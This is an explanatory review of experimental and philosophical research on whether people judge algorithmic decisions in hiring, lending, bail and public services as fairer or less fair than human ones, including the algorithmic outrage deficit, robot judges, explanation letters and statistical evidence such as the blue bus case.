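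In a second experiment, 369 people chose between a biased human and a program that ignored demographic characteristics, for decisions about hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. 63% chose the human when the bias was in their favour, 37% when they did not know its direction, and 19% when it was against them. Participants were asked which procedure they would prefer *if they wanted to secure the outcome*, so their answers show how people pursue their interests and not what they think is fair. The answers still show that many people treat impartiality as protection against other people's prejudice and will give it up when the prejudice helps them.

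People do not always choose an AI interviewer when it could protect them from contempt. In a third experiment, 318 participants imagined being a retail manager whom others in the industry either respected or looked down on. Most of those who imagined being looked down on still chose a human interviewer, though 41% chose an AI, compared with 19% of those who imagined being respected.

In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) report that people are less likely to see a gender or racial disparity as biased when an algorithm produces it than when a person does. They attribute this to people's belief that an algorithm ignores individual characteristics and applies its rules blindly, which leads them to expect equal treatment. The effect appeared among members of stigmatised groups as well as in the general population.

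This is the second step of the delegation argument, and people seem to conclude more from it than it supports. Applying one rule to everybody can still produce large differences in results, as the single risk threshold did in the COMPAS dispute. The rule itself can also be bad. For example, a program could deduct points from every applicant who had attended a women's college.

Bonezzi and Ostinelli also found that the belief led people to endorse the stereotypes that fuel discrimination and made them less willing to act against a possibly discriminatory outcome. This may be because people who have ruled out bias need another explanation for why fewer women get the job, and "women are worse at it" comes easily to mind.

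### The algorithmic outrage deficit

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues give a different explanation, based on motive, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In most of their eight studies, participants read about AeonTech, a fictional technology company that hires almost no women. An audit traces this to the first stage of hiring, where either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm systematically gives women lower ratings on a scale of one to five stars.

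In the second study, which analysed answers from 770 Americans, outrage at the discrimination averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist. Ratings of the decider's prejudice, based on statements such as "dislikes women", averaged 59 for the algorithm and 75 for the specialist. Statistically, this difference in perceived prejudice accounted for the whole difference in outrage. This outrage gap, which Bigman and colleagues call the *algorithmic outrage deficit*, was not significant in their first 240 participants, so they registered a plan to recruit more. Five further experiments, on race, age and gender discrimination, also found the deficit, with effects ranging from 0.26 standard deviations in a British sample of about 1,500 to 0.80 in a sample of 122.

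Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger difference between their outrage at the human and at the algorithm, so ignorance of technology does not explain the deficit.

A company may not gain much from the deficit, though. In the third study, participants rated their outrage at AeonTech before and after learning of the discrimination. Beforehand, they were more outraged if it used an algorithm (24 compared with 11 for a human). Learning of the discrimination raised outrage less for the algorithm, but the final ratings, 65 and 60, did not differ significantly. But participants in another study, who judged two companies side by side, rated the one with the discriminating algorithm slightly less negatively (54 compared with 60). They also gave less credit to a company whose algorithm helped women than to one whose specialist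 did (42 compared with 51), as we would expect if motive matters for praise as well as blame.

Legal judgments showed a larger difference. Bigman and colleagues told 225 men that rejected applicants were suing a company for intentional discrimination. The men's agreement that the company was liable averaged 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had rated the applicants and 67 when a specialist had. But they had read that this kind of lawsuit requires proof of intentional prejudice, so the lower figure for the algorithm may reflect a sensible reading of the law rather than leniency towards computers.

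The researchers tested whether motive causes the outrage by varying what people knew about the programmers. They analysed answers from 783 Americans and Canadians, who gave both ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who discriminated | Prejudiced motive | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from a company known as hostile to women | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, programmers not mentioned | 4.20 | 5.52 |
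| Algorithm from an egalitarian company founded by women | 3.79 | 4.96 |

When the programmers looked sexist, the deficit disappeared, which suggests that people connect a computer with those who made it. People were less outraged, by almost a full point, when the programmers had an egalitarian reputation, even though the women whom the algorithm rejected were in the same position whoever had programmed it.

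In a further test of this explanation, describing the algorithm as humanlike, with tastes and opinions of its own, raised its perceived prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100 but left outrage unchanged at 52. Bigman and colleagues suggest that a humanlike description also makes people more trusting and forgiving, which cancels out the effect of prejudice. That is possible, but if perceived motive simply caused outrage, outrage should have risen. They also suggest that discrimination by algorithms may provoke less outrage than discrimination by people because people think bias is easier to remove from an algorithm.

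The deficit may also be smaller among the people being discriminated against. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women, but the reduction among women was only borderline significant. Bonezzi and Ostinelli, however, found their effect in stigmatised groups as well. Sarial-Abi (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, suggests a way to reconcile such findings. Across four experiments and an analysis of existing data, members of legally protected groups responded more negatively when an algorithm seemed to sort people into social categories as humans do. If this explains the difference, an algorithm benefits from being thought impartial only as long as it appears to ignore those categories.

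*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) contradicts the basic finding. In its four studies, with 1,252 participants, people saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both sets of studies, so rivalry between laboratories does not explain the conflict. The 2022 paper is a conference poster, so the eight studies and their replications deserve more weight, but the conflict makes it unsafe to assume that people always see computers as innocent of prejudice. Years of news about biased algorithms may have taught some people to expect sexism from them, although nobody has tested that explanation here.

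Even in the studies that found a deficit, participants did not accept the delegation argument. They agreed that the algorithm had discriminated (80 out of 100, compared with 89 for the specialist), and their outrage stayed above the midpoint of the scale. They rated the algorithm's prejudice at 54 in the first study and 59 in the second, which suggests they did not believe that computers cannot be prejudiced. Lima (2025) similarly found that people considered algorithmic discrimination in hiring largely unfair, whatever they had read about it. Explaining that algorithms learn from past human bias made little or no difference.

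These studies do not test the part of the argument about accuracy. Participants who read about AeonTech did not learn whether the star ratings predicted job performance, and the Norwegian employees read that the algorithm had kept out "talented and qualified" women, so it was plainly making mistakes. A proper test would describe a human and an algorithm that make the same accurate predictions, with the same gap between men and women, and ask participants whether anyone has grounds for complaint. It is a separate question how people rate human and computer decisions when nobody mentions discrimination, and there they often favour the human.

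### Where the argument fails

Suppose a company wants to hire people who will stay, so it trains a model to predict who will leave within two years. Women have been leaving more often because managers pass them over for promotion. The model therefore gives women lower scores. It has no feelings about women, it applies one rule to everyone, and its predictions are accurate. A woman it rejects still has an obvious complaint, because the company is refusing to hire her on the basis of its own treatment of women. Bigman and colleagues mention a case like this as one way algorithms come to discriminate.

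The company could have chosen a different target, such as the quality of people's work, and the model might then have shown no gap. People choose the target, and Kleinberg and colleagues describe such choices as the weak point of every algorithm. People also choose which facts the model may use and which past cases it learns from. Amazon developed a program that marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and later scrapped it. A program can learn to do this by imitating past decisions in which people preferred men.

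Someone also has to set the threshold that the computer applies. A defendant who thinks a court's threshold is too low can object to the officials who chose it.

These human choices can be prejudiced even though the computer isn't. A bank that uses postcode scores to turn away black applicants is as racist as one whose clerks do it in person. A program can also process far more applications than a clerk, so applying a bad rule consistently may harm many more people.

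A complaint against whoever designed or bought the software is still a complaint about the decision. A defender of the argument could correctly reply that all these complaints are about people and that nobody has shown the computer to be unfair, but that doesn't help the bank.

The argument for using a computer is much more plausible if people have chosen the target, data and threshold well, but then most of the fairness comes from those choices. The computer applies the rule consistently, whereas a person might bend it for a friend or apply it more harshly to someone they dislike. This is a real advantage over a loan officer who decides by instinct, but a much smaller one over a conscientious clerk who follows the same written rule.

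A procedure can also be unfair without prejudice, favouritism or inconsistency. Leventhal's rules include the chance to correct mistakes. If a credit agency mixes up two people with the same name and the bank offers no appeal, the person who loses the loan has been treated unfairly by the procedure, even if the model is highly accurate overall and nobody involved is prejudiced. Narayanan (2026), in *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?*, argues more generally that researchers cannot understand the many harms of automated decisions by looking only for discrimination, and must also examine the organisations and politics around them.

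American employment law recognises some complaints that do not depend on motive. Under *disparate impact*, an employer can be liable for a test that rejects far more women than men, even if nobody intended that result. The employer can defend the test by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Evidence that the test predicts performance therefore helps the employer answer the complaint, but does not show that there were no grounds for making it.

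## Why do people often rate the same decision as less fair when a computer makes it?

People usually don't consider ordinary decisions fairer when a computer makes them, even though participants in most of the discrimination experiments were less outraged at an algorithm than at a human who had done the same thing. This suggests that fairness means more to them than freedom from prejudice. When researchers describe the same decision to everybody and vary only who made it, they often find a modest preference for the human. Some of that preference remains even among people who think the computer is just as accurate.

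### Tasks that seem to need human judgment

In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) expected people to see an algorithm as fairer than a manager on tasks where a manager's preferences could affect the decision, such as hiring, because an algorithm has no emotions and follows the same procedure every time. In September 2016, 228 Mechanical Turk workers read about a workplace decision made by either a manager or an algorithm. The four tasks studied were assigning and scheduling work, which call for mechanical skills, and hiring people and evaluating their work, which call for skills that people think of as human, such as intuition.

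Participants considered the manager and the algorithm equally fair at the mechanical tasks, but at the human tasks they considered the algorithm less fair, trusted it less and felt worse about its decisions. They said it lacked intuition and could not make subjective judgments, and that being evaluated by a machine was dehumanising. Lee was right that people consider algorithms objective, since participants gave this as a reason for rating them fair at mechanical tasks. But in hiring, objectivity did not make up for a lack of judgment. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, still cites the experiment as confirmation that the type of decision matters.

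### Four ways to divide the work

A computer can also share a decision with a person. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 American Mechanical Turk workers about three public decisions: where the police should search everyone for weapons, which students a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. Each decision rests on a prediction of violence, graduation or employment. Participants read all three scenarios with the same division of labour, which was one of four:

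- An official assesses the case and decides alone.
- An algorithm assesses the case, but the official always makes a separate assessment before deciding.
- The official usually relies on the algorithm alone and only sometimes analyses the case.
- The algorithm assesses the case and decides, and the official cannot override it.

Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 without learning the outcome of any case.

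| Who decides | All scenarios | Policing | School | Refugees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Algorithm, with strong human involvement | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Algorithm, with weak human involvement | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

On average, participants rated full automation lowest and strong human involvement highest in every scenario. But the differences were small, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale. Participants did not rate the official who usually follows the algorithm significantly lower than the official who works alone. They seem to accept a computer doing most of the work as long as a person can step in.

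In the policing scenario, participants did not rate human decisions as fairer than fully automated ones, because they rated a police officer's decisions lower than those of other officials. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that these lower ratings reflect a loss of trust in the police after abuses such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

Unlike the other versions, the fully automated one removes both the official's assessment and the power to override the computer. Some participants may have had no objection to a computer's assessment but disliked a procedure in which nobody can correct a mistake. Such a procedure would break one of Leventhal's rules. The experiment cannot separate these objections because it did not include an automated decision with a right of appeal to a person.

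### What perceived accuracy explains

Participants also rated how accurate they thought each procedure's predictions would be. These ratings were closely related to their fairness ratings, with each extra point of perceived accuracy associated with about 0.6 more points of perceived fairness. This fits the strong link that Albach and Wright found for single features.

Yet perceived accuracy explains very little of the low fairness rating for full automation. Participants considered the algorithm almost as accurate as the official (4.83 compared with 4.90, not a significant difference). Each additional point of perceived accuracy went with 0.6 more points of fairness, so this difference accounts for only about 0.04 points of the 0.25-point gap in fairness. When the researchers held perceived accuracy constant in their statistical model, the gap was still 0.21.

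By contrast, the preference for strong human involvement seems to depend partly on expected accuracy. Participants expected an official and an algorithm working together to be more accurate than an official alone (5.2 compared with 4.9). They also rated the joint procedure 0.25 points fairer, but the difference fell to 0.11 points when perceived accuracy was held constant.

Even if perceived accuracy is the best predictor of how fair people find a procedure, it can't explain why they prefer one decider to another when they think both are equally accurate. An agency that replaced its officials with an equally accurate computer should therefore expect lower fairness ratings. On these figures, the computer would have to seem about a third of a point more accurate than the official to be rated as equally fair. This estimate assumes that beliefs about accuracy cause the fairness ratings and are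 not partly a result of them.

### Robot judges

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested the same question in hypothetical legal cases. American participants read about a man who loses a legal decision. In one scenario, an arbitrator refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera. In the others, a judge denies him bail on a drug charge or gives him the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the decision instead of a human, and the text described both as highly competent.

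In the first experiment, with 1,710 people, the average fairness rating on a 7-point scale was 0.47 points lower for the algorithm than for a human. In a second experiment, in which 5,086 people read only about bail, the gap was 0.58 points.

Lee's results suggest that the gap should be larger for sentencing, where a judge must weigh a person's character, than for checking a lens. The gap was 0.56 points for the sentence and 0.35 for the refund, but the difference between the two was far from statistically significant. Any effect of the distinction between human and mechanical tasks was too small for this experiment to detect.

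Chen and colleagues also varied the procedure. Some participants read that John had a hearing. If an algorithm was deciding, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Separately, some participants read that the reasoning followed a flowchart that anyone could retrace. In the second experiment, the hearing and the flowchart each raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points, and the increase did not clearly differ between the human and the algorithm. Participants rated an algorithm that held a hearing and decided in an understandable way about as fair as a human who did neither, which Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". Participants still rated a human who did both as fairer than an algorithm that did both.

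To explain the gap, the researchers asked participants how accurate the decision-maker was, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John had had a good chance to make his case. They then used *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of the gap each belief explained. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, beliefs about whether all the facts were considered for 27%, beliefs about understanding for 12%, and beliefs about John's chance to make his case for 2%.

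Doubts about accuracy explained part of the gap for robot judges but hardly any of the gap for automated officials, perhaps because the participants had different beliefs. Participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment thought the computer was about as accurate as the official, while those judging John's bail seem to have trusted the algorithm less, even though they had read that it was very accurate. In both experiments, most of the gap remained after the researchers accounted for perceived accuracy.

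Proof of superior accuracy could eventually close the gap or even reverse it, as Chen and colleagues think, but they estimate that about 0.42 of the 0.59 points would remain if people thought human and robot judges were equally accurate. Their estimates also assume that nothing else, such as a general dislike of robot judges, affects both people's beliefs about the judge and their fairness ratings. The researchers could not test this assumption.

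### Identical predictions, with the mistakes in view

Some evidence suggests that such a dislike affects judgments of accuracy. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 Mechanical Turk workers ten loan applicants, each with a predicted chance of repaying. They attributed the predictions either to a "credit analyst" or to a "statistical model". After seeing each applicant, participants learned whether that person had repaid. Under either label, six predictions were right, and the other four were predictions of default for applicants who repaid.

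Before the first mistake, participants rated the analyst and the model about equally. By the end, they rated the model's predictions about a third of a standard deviation less fair and were about half a standard deviation less willing to let their own bank use it.

Participants also rated the model as less accurate than the analyst, although they had just seen all of its mistakes, which were the same as the analyst's. The low accuracy rating may therefore be part of people's negative reaction to a computer rather than the cause of that reaction. If so, the 29% that Chen's team attributes to accuracy could be too high.

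The researchers also varied who suffered from the mistakes. For some participants, all four mistakes affected women, which meant the analyst or model had rejected every woman who would have repaid. For the rest, two affected women and two affected men. Participants lowered their ratings after the first mistake in every version. When the mistakes were biased, ratings fell more for the model than for the analyst, with fairness ratings falling 0.43 standard deviations further. When the mistakes were not biased, the declines for the model and the analyst did not differ significantly.

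In their written comments, participants who had seen the model's predictions were more likely to complain that the predictions were unfair to women. One person who had seen the analyst make the same biased predictions called the analyst "very fair".

Mok and colleagues conclude that people punish algorithms more for biased mistakes. This seems to contradict the experiments in which a disparity looked less biased when an algorithm had produced it, but the evidence for their conclusion is much weaker than the evidence for the general gap in fairness ratings. Each of the four groups had only about 45 people. The researchers compared which differences were significant but did not report a direct test of whether bias widened the gap. With four mistakes shuffled among ten applicants, the first mistake comes at about the second applicant on average, when hardly anyone could have noticed a pattern.

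The participants were also judging different things. In the AeonTech studies they rated their outrage and the decider's prejudice, whereas here they judged the quality of predictions that were plainly wrong. Someone can believe that a statistical model isn't prejudiced against women and still think it is a bad way to decide who gets a loan.

### Giving reasons

Public bodies can more easily change how they explain a decision than how people feel about computers. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three letters of refusal. One refused an asylum seeker a move to a reception centre near his sister, another refused a mother a daycare place for her daughter, and the third refused a student a place in a master's programme. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

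Some letters gave no reason. Others said only that the decision followed the applicable regulations, or stated the general rule. The most specific letters explained either why the request had failed or what would have changed the result. In the daycare case, one of these said that the centres the mother had chosen had no free places, and the other said that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

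The table shows how much each explanation raised fairness ratings, on a 7-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

| Explanation | Official's decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The decision followed the regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Why this request failed | +0.82 | +1.22 |

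Specific reasons raised the computer's ratings more than the official's. The gap between their ratings was over 0.47 points when the letter gave no reason or only a general one, but about 0.2 points when it gave a specific one. With specific reasons, the gap was no longer significant in the asylum and student cases, though it was in the daycare case. The reason given mattered more than who made the decision. Participants rated an automated refusal that explained why the request had failed about 0.6 points higher than an official's refusal with no explanation.

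Readers may assume that an official has looked at the facts even if the letter does not mention them, but want evidence that a computer has done so. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it would fit the bail results, where doubts about whether the algorithm had considered all the facts explained almost as much of the gap as doubts about accuracy. It might also explain why understandable reasoning helped human and robot judges equally, since participants were told that anyone could retrace the reasoning in John's case but never saw it.

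The decisions in these letters were also easy to explain. An office can say in one sentence that no place is free, and the applicant can see that this settles the matter. There may be no comparable reason to give when a model combines many weak statistical signals. A higher rating also does not show that people understood more, since even the uninformative sentence about regulations raised it.

### Decisions about oneself, and newer studies

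Participants in all these experiments judged what happened to strangers. People may react differently when the outcome is their own. *For me or against me?* reports six experiments, with 2,794 participants, on decisions that went for or against the person judging them. When a decision went against them, people considered AI fairer than a human and reacted less negatively.

John Smith and the German applicants also received unfavorable decisions, but in those cases people rated the human's decision as fairer. Perhaps people feel personally slighted when another person rejects them, but don't feel this when they read about a stranger's rejection. None of these experiments directly compared people who were rejected themselves with people who judged someone else's case.

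In *AI-Based Decision Making* (March 2026), Esch, Fares and colleagues studied a real decision at a German university, where 329 students listed their preferred topics for course work and were then each given one. Some were told that their lecturer had allocated the topics and others that an AI had, although the process was identical. The label made no difference to how fair they considered the allocation, how much they trusted it or how satisfied they were. Students who liked their topic considered the process fairer. The researchers had expected students to prefer the lecturer. However, Lee also found no gap for mechanical tasks, and matching people to listed preferences is close to what Lee would call one.

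Other results are mixed too. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite work by Nagtegaal in which public employees considered algorithms fairer for simple tasks and humans fairer for complex ones that are hard to quantify. They also cite Araujo and co-authors, who found that people considered automated decisions fairer when the consequences were severe. *A Meta-Analysis and Review About the (Un)Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2023) combined earlier results from human resources and concluded that aversion to algorithms prevails. The strength of this aversion varied between groups of cultures, but not with the participants' average age or the share of women.

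It is unclear whether the gap shrinks as people get used to AI. Lee found a gap for hiring in 2016, while Esch and colleagues, who began collecting data in 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular, found none. But the tasks were so different that we can learn almost nothing about familiarity from comparing them. Henning and Langenbach still found a clear gap in Germany in a paper from 2024. To show a change over time, researchers would have to repeat an older experiment with the same wording and a similar sample, and none of these teams did. The meta-analysis is weak evidence against a large effect of familiarity, because younger samples, which have probably used more AI, did not react differently.

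### Impartial, but a poor judge of a case

People can believe that a computer is unprejudiced but bad at judging a particular case. In the experiment by Claudy's team, participants thought the AI was more impartial than the manager, yet most wanted the manager to decide their own application. Lee's participants praised algorithms for their objectivity but criticised them for lacking intuition. An impartial decider can still treat someone unfairly by overlooking a fact that should have settled the case. Many people also want individual consideration for its own sake.

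Which belief matters more to people probably depends on what the case makes them think about. Participants who read about AeonTech knew that the company had discriminated, so they thought about who had behaved badly, and a computer seemed less likely to have a bad motive. Nothing in John Smith's bail case suggested prejudice, so people wondered whether the judge had considered everything.

When people distrust the human decider, the human advantage in perceived fairness should shrink or reverse, as it did for the police. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also describe an experiment by Miller and Keiser on traffic enforcement, in which black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force had few black officers.

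This account fits most of the results, but it combines answers from different experiments. Chen's team did not ask participants whether the judge was biased, and the AeonTech studies did not measure whether participants thought the algorithm judged applicants well. The account also doesn't easily explain results on admissions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that American participants considered a school's admissions board fairer than an algorithm. But they cite a survey by Marcinkowski and co-authors in which students considered an algorithm both fairer and less biased than a university's admissions committee. Perhaps the students had more reason to suspect the committee of favouritism, but neither study measured that suspicion in a way that could confirm this.

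## How do people weigh accuracy against being treated as an individual?

Someone can accept that a model is accurate and that nobody behind it is prejudiced, and still object to a decision because it rested on how other people behaved. Suppose a court uses a calibrated model to predict which defendants will miss their trial if released on bail, so that of every 100 people released with a score of 70%, 70 miss it. The court detains everyone who scores 50% or above, including Daniel, who scores 70%. But Daniel intended to turn up, and he is one of the 30 in 100 who would have done so.

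The score is right about the 100 people who share Daniel's recorded features, but it cannot show which of them he is. Daniel knows whether he intends to appear, but the court does not. Telling the court hardly helps, because many of the 70 would say the same, and some would mean it. Cen and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that a defendant who is denied bail can never show that he would have appeared. Nobody will count him as a false positive, because detention prevents anyone from observing what he would have done.

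The court is right 70 times if it detains all 100 people and 30 times if it releases them all. A court that has only the score and wants to be right as often as possible should therefore detain Daniel.

### What individual treatment could mean

Daniel might want the court to use more facts about him. In *'We are all Different'* (2011), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen describes treating people as individuals in roughly this way, as taking account of the relevant information that is reasonably available. That information can include statistics about similar people. On this view, the court may consult the model, but it wrongs Daniel if it ignores a letter from his employer.

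A defendant might instead want a hearing, where he can decide which facts to raise. A hearing can make the court more or less accurate. Suppose the court asks all 100 defendants for a letter from an employer. Of the 30 who would appear, 18 have one, and so do 14 of the 70 who would not. The court releases the 32 people with letters, of whom 14, or 44%, would not appear. Now suppose the judge releases the 20 most likeable defendants instead, and likeability has nothing to do with turning up. Six of those 20 would appear.

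| What the court does | Rightly released | Wrongly released | Rightly detained | Wrongly detained | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detains everyone | 0 | 0 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Releases people with a letter | 18 | 14 | 56 | 12 | 74 |
| Releases the 20 most likeable | 6 | 14 | 56 | 24 | 62 |

The letters improve accuracy, but they only sort the defendants into two smaller groups. If Daniel is self-employed and has no letter, the closer look raises his risk to 56 in 68, or 82%. Releasing likeable people results in eight fewer correct decisions. According to Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, human reviewers can respond to new arguments in ways machines cannot, but adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes.

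The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson connects individual treatment with autonomy. Roughly, he thinks decision-makers should give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has chosen to live, and should not treat that person's future choices as though someone else had already made them. If Daniel attended every earlier court date, the court should give that fact some weight. Cen and Raghavan raise a similar concern about university admissions. A university that uses a model to predict a student's performance holds the student responsible for how earlier students did, and adding more features only makes those earlier students more similar to the applicant.

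The most demanding version would forbid the court to rely on group averages at all. One possible replacement comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), which argues that evidence about a particular case must have a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. The colour of a taxi in an accident helps to cause a witness's testimony that it was red, but nothing about the accident causes red taxis to be common in the town. A trial next month can't cause evidence today, but Daniel's intention to attend could cause both his attendance and his request for a day off work. The arrest rate in his neighbourhood has no such connection to his plans.

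### Does every judgment generalise?

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer replies that no decision can be fully individual. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in the same textbook as *Relative notions of fairness*, illustrates this with a highly skilled driver who wants to insure a bright red sports car. The insurer quotes a high price because such cars have more accidents, and the driver objects to being grouped with their other owners. But the insurer can account for the driver's skill only by comparing it with that of other drivers. Even if it installs a device to record how the driver drives, it still has to check how often people who drive that way have crashed. On Schauer's view, the insurer's mistake was to leave out the driver's skill, which was relevant.

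The same holds for a judge who meets Daniel and believes him. The judge trusts his request for a day off because people who make such requests usually turn up. Without that generalisation, the request would not be evidence that Daniel will turn up. Thomson's causal connection does not avoid the problem, because the judge has to learn from other cases how reliable such a connection is. So Schauer's reply defeats the demand to avoid group averages entirely.

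The argument that every selection method generalises is a weak answer to some demands to be treated as an individual. *Relative notions of fairness* gives the example of a fire service that excludes women because fewer of them meet its strength requirement. The service could instead give every applicant a fitness test. The test also generalises, since it uses lifting weights in a gym to predict whether someone can carry people out of buildings. But a strong woman has a complaint against the ban that she does not have against the test, because the test measures her own strength.

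People who look alike in the data may also have little in common. *Discrimination, Fairness, and the Use of Algorithms* (Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen, 2023) describes Greene's argument about questionnaires that ask whether someone has criminal associates. Some people who answer yes have friends who encourage them to commit crimes, and others do not.

A hearing can reveal such problems. The textbook chapter describes an automated system for deciding eligibility for a state-funded caregiver. One field was for foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. Anyone reviewing the case could have seen the error, but the software had no place to record the amputation.

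A model can use only a limited number of facts. Cen and Raghavan describe a medical model that predicts by looking up similar patients. If developers add each patient's height and weight at every age, hardly any earlier patients will match, so the prediction will rest on very little evidence. Collecting facts also takes money and reduces privacy. Schauer and Lippert-Rasmussen think a decision-maker may stop collecting them when the burdens outweigh the benefits, but the textbook chapter raises the question of whose burdens and benefits should count. Daniel would gladly spend a day collecting documents to avoid months in jail, and the court saves very little by using a process that doesn't consider them.

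### Refusing to blame the bus company

Mock trials show that people care about the kind of evidence as well as how probable it makes a conclusion. In experiments the psychologist Gary Wells published in 1992, participants judged a case in which a bus killed a woman's dog and she could not tell which company owned the bus. Some participants learned that Blue Bus accounted for 80% of the bus traffic on that road and Grey Bus for the other 20%. Others learned that an attendant had recorded a blue bus there around the time of the accident, and that such records were wrong 20% of the time.

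Both groups estimated, on average, about an 80% chance that a blue bus was responsible. But only 8.2% of the people who had read about the traffic found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of those who had read about the attendant. Psychologists call this difference the *Wells effect*. A civil claim normally needs only to be more likely true than false, so 80% should have been enough in both cases.

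Thomson's account seems to fit, because the passing bus helped to cause the attendant's record but not the company's share of the traffic. It fits less well with two further versions, in which the bus that hit the dog left tyre tracks and an official examined them. In one, the official found that the tracks matched 80% of the blue buses and 20% of the grey ones. In the other, he used a technique that was right 80% of the time and said he believed a blue bus was responsible. The bus helped to cause the evidence in both versions, but participants mostly held the company liable only when the official said he believed a blue bus was responsible.

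Wells suggested that people want evidence that the facts could prove right or wrong. If a grey bus killed the dog, the official's belief was false, but the statement that the tracks match 80% of blue buses is still true. Like the statement about the tracks, Daniel's score stays correct whether or not he turns up. If Wells is right, people might more readily accept a system that outputs "this man will miss his trial" and is right 70% of the time, even though it gives the court no more information. That is a guess, because these experiments did not involve predictions.

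Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, found some support for another explanation, that people hesitate to find against the Blue Bus Company when they can easily imagine a grey bus causing the accident. When the official admitted under cross-examination that a grey bus could have caused it, participants found against the company less often, although their estimates of the probability that a blue bus was responsible stayed the same.

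Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes (2012) asked participants more directly about fairness. Those who agreed that it is unfair to blame the company without proof that it hit the dog were much more likely to decide in its favour. Their answer about fairness and their verdict may express the same judgment, so the result does not show that a belief about fairness caused the verdict.

Legal training does not seem to remove the reluctance to base a verdict on statistics. In *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, McKinlay (2017) gave 67 law students a mock trial in which statistics put the chance of liability at 70%, 51% or 50.01%. The study tested whether it would help to explain the standard of proof as a probability of 51%, and concluded that statistical evidence still did not reliably lead to the correct verdict.

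Philosophers mostly agree with the reluctant jurors. Ross, a philosopher of legal proof, describes defending liability in the bus case as heretical in the recent literature. But he takes seriously a question Enoch, Spectre and Fisher raised in 2012 about why the law should care what kind of evidence it uses if following the statistics reliably gives the right verdict. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics alone should be enough even for a criminal conviction. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, considers a prisoner who is 96% likely to be guilty based on statistics. An eyewitness can also be mistaken, but people notice that risk less because nobody can put an exact number on it. The same may be true of bail. Daniel's score shows a 30% chance that jailing him is a mistake, while a judge's impression of him may be wrong more often, but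 nobody sees a figure for it.

The bus case also differs from most algorithmic decisions. Jurors must decide who is to blame for something that has already happened, and they may suspect that the plaintiff could have found a witness. A bank deciding on a loan has to predict whether the borrower will repay, which no one can have witnessed yet. People may accept statistics more readily when they know that no better evidence exists.

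### Numbers without context

In research on employment, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) proposed in *When eliminating bias isn't fair* that people expect an algorithm to turn a person's qualities into numbers and so lose the context in which those qualities make sense.

In one experiment, 199 Mechanical Turk workers read that either managers or an algorithm had chosen which half of a company's employees to promote or lay off. On average, they rated the managers 4.92 out of 7 for fairness and the algorithm 4.21. Participants thought that both gave about the same weight to measurable things such as hours worked, but that the algorithm gave less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude (4.53 compared with 5.43).

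They also guessed that the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did, about 7.5 compared with 6. This doesn't fit well with the idea that individual treatment means using more facts. People seem to care which facts a decision-maker uses, and more facts of the wrong kind don't satisfy them.

In a larger study, Newman and colleagues had 1,654 employees of a private university read about a new procedure for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. The researchers varied whether a team or an algorithm made the decisions, and whether the decisions were based on measurable factors, such as completed projects, or on qualities such as leadership and potential for growth.

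| What varied | Average fairness rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Human resources team | 3.52 |
| Algorithm | 3.35 |
| Qualities such as leadership | 3.58 |
| Measurable factors | 3.30 |

The kind of information used affected perceived fairness slightly more than whether an algorithm or a team used it, though both differences were small. People still saw an algorithm that considered leadership as less fair than a team that did.

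In another study, 197 students read about performance reviews in which employees recorded a video to explain their achievements and put their sales figures in context. Either a manager or an algorithm assessed the figures and the video. Participants again rated the algorithm as less fair (3.87 compared with 4.35), and they agreed more strongly that it would reduce them to a number and lose information about them. The chance to explain apparently did not remove the difference in fairness ratings, but every participant read about the video, so we can't tell whether it helped.

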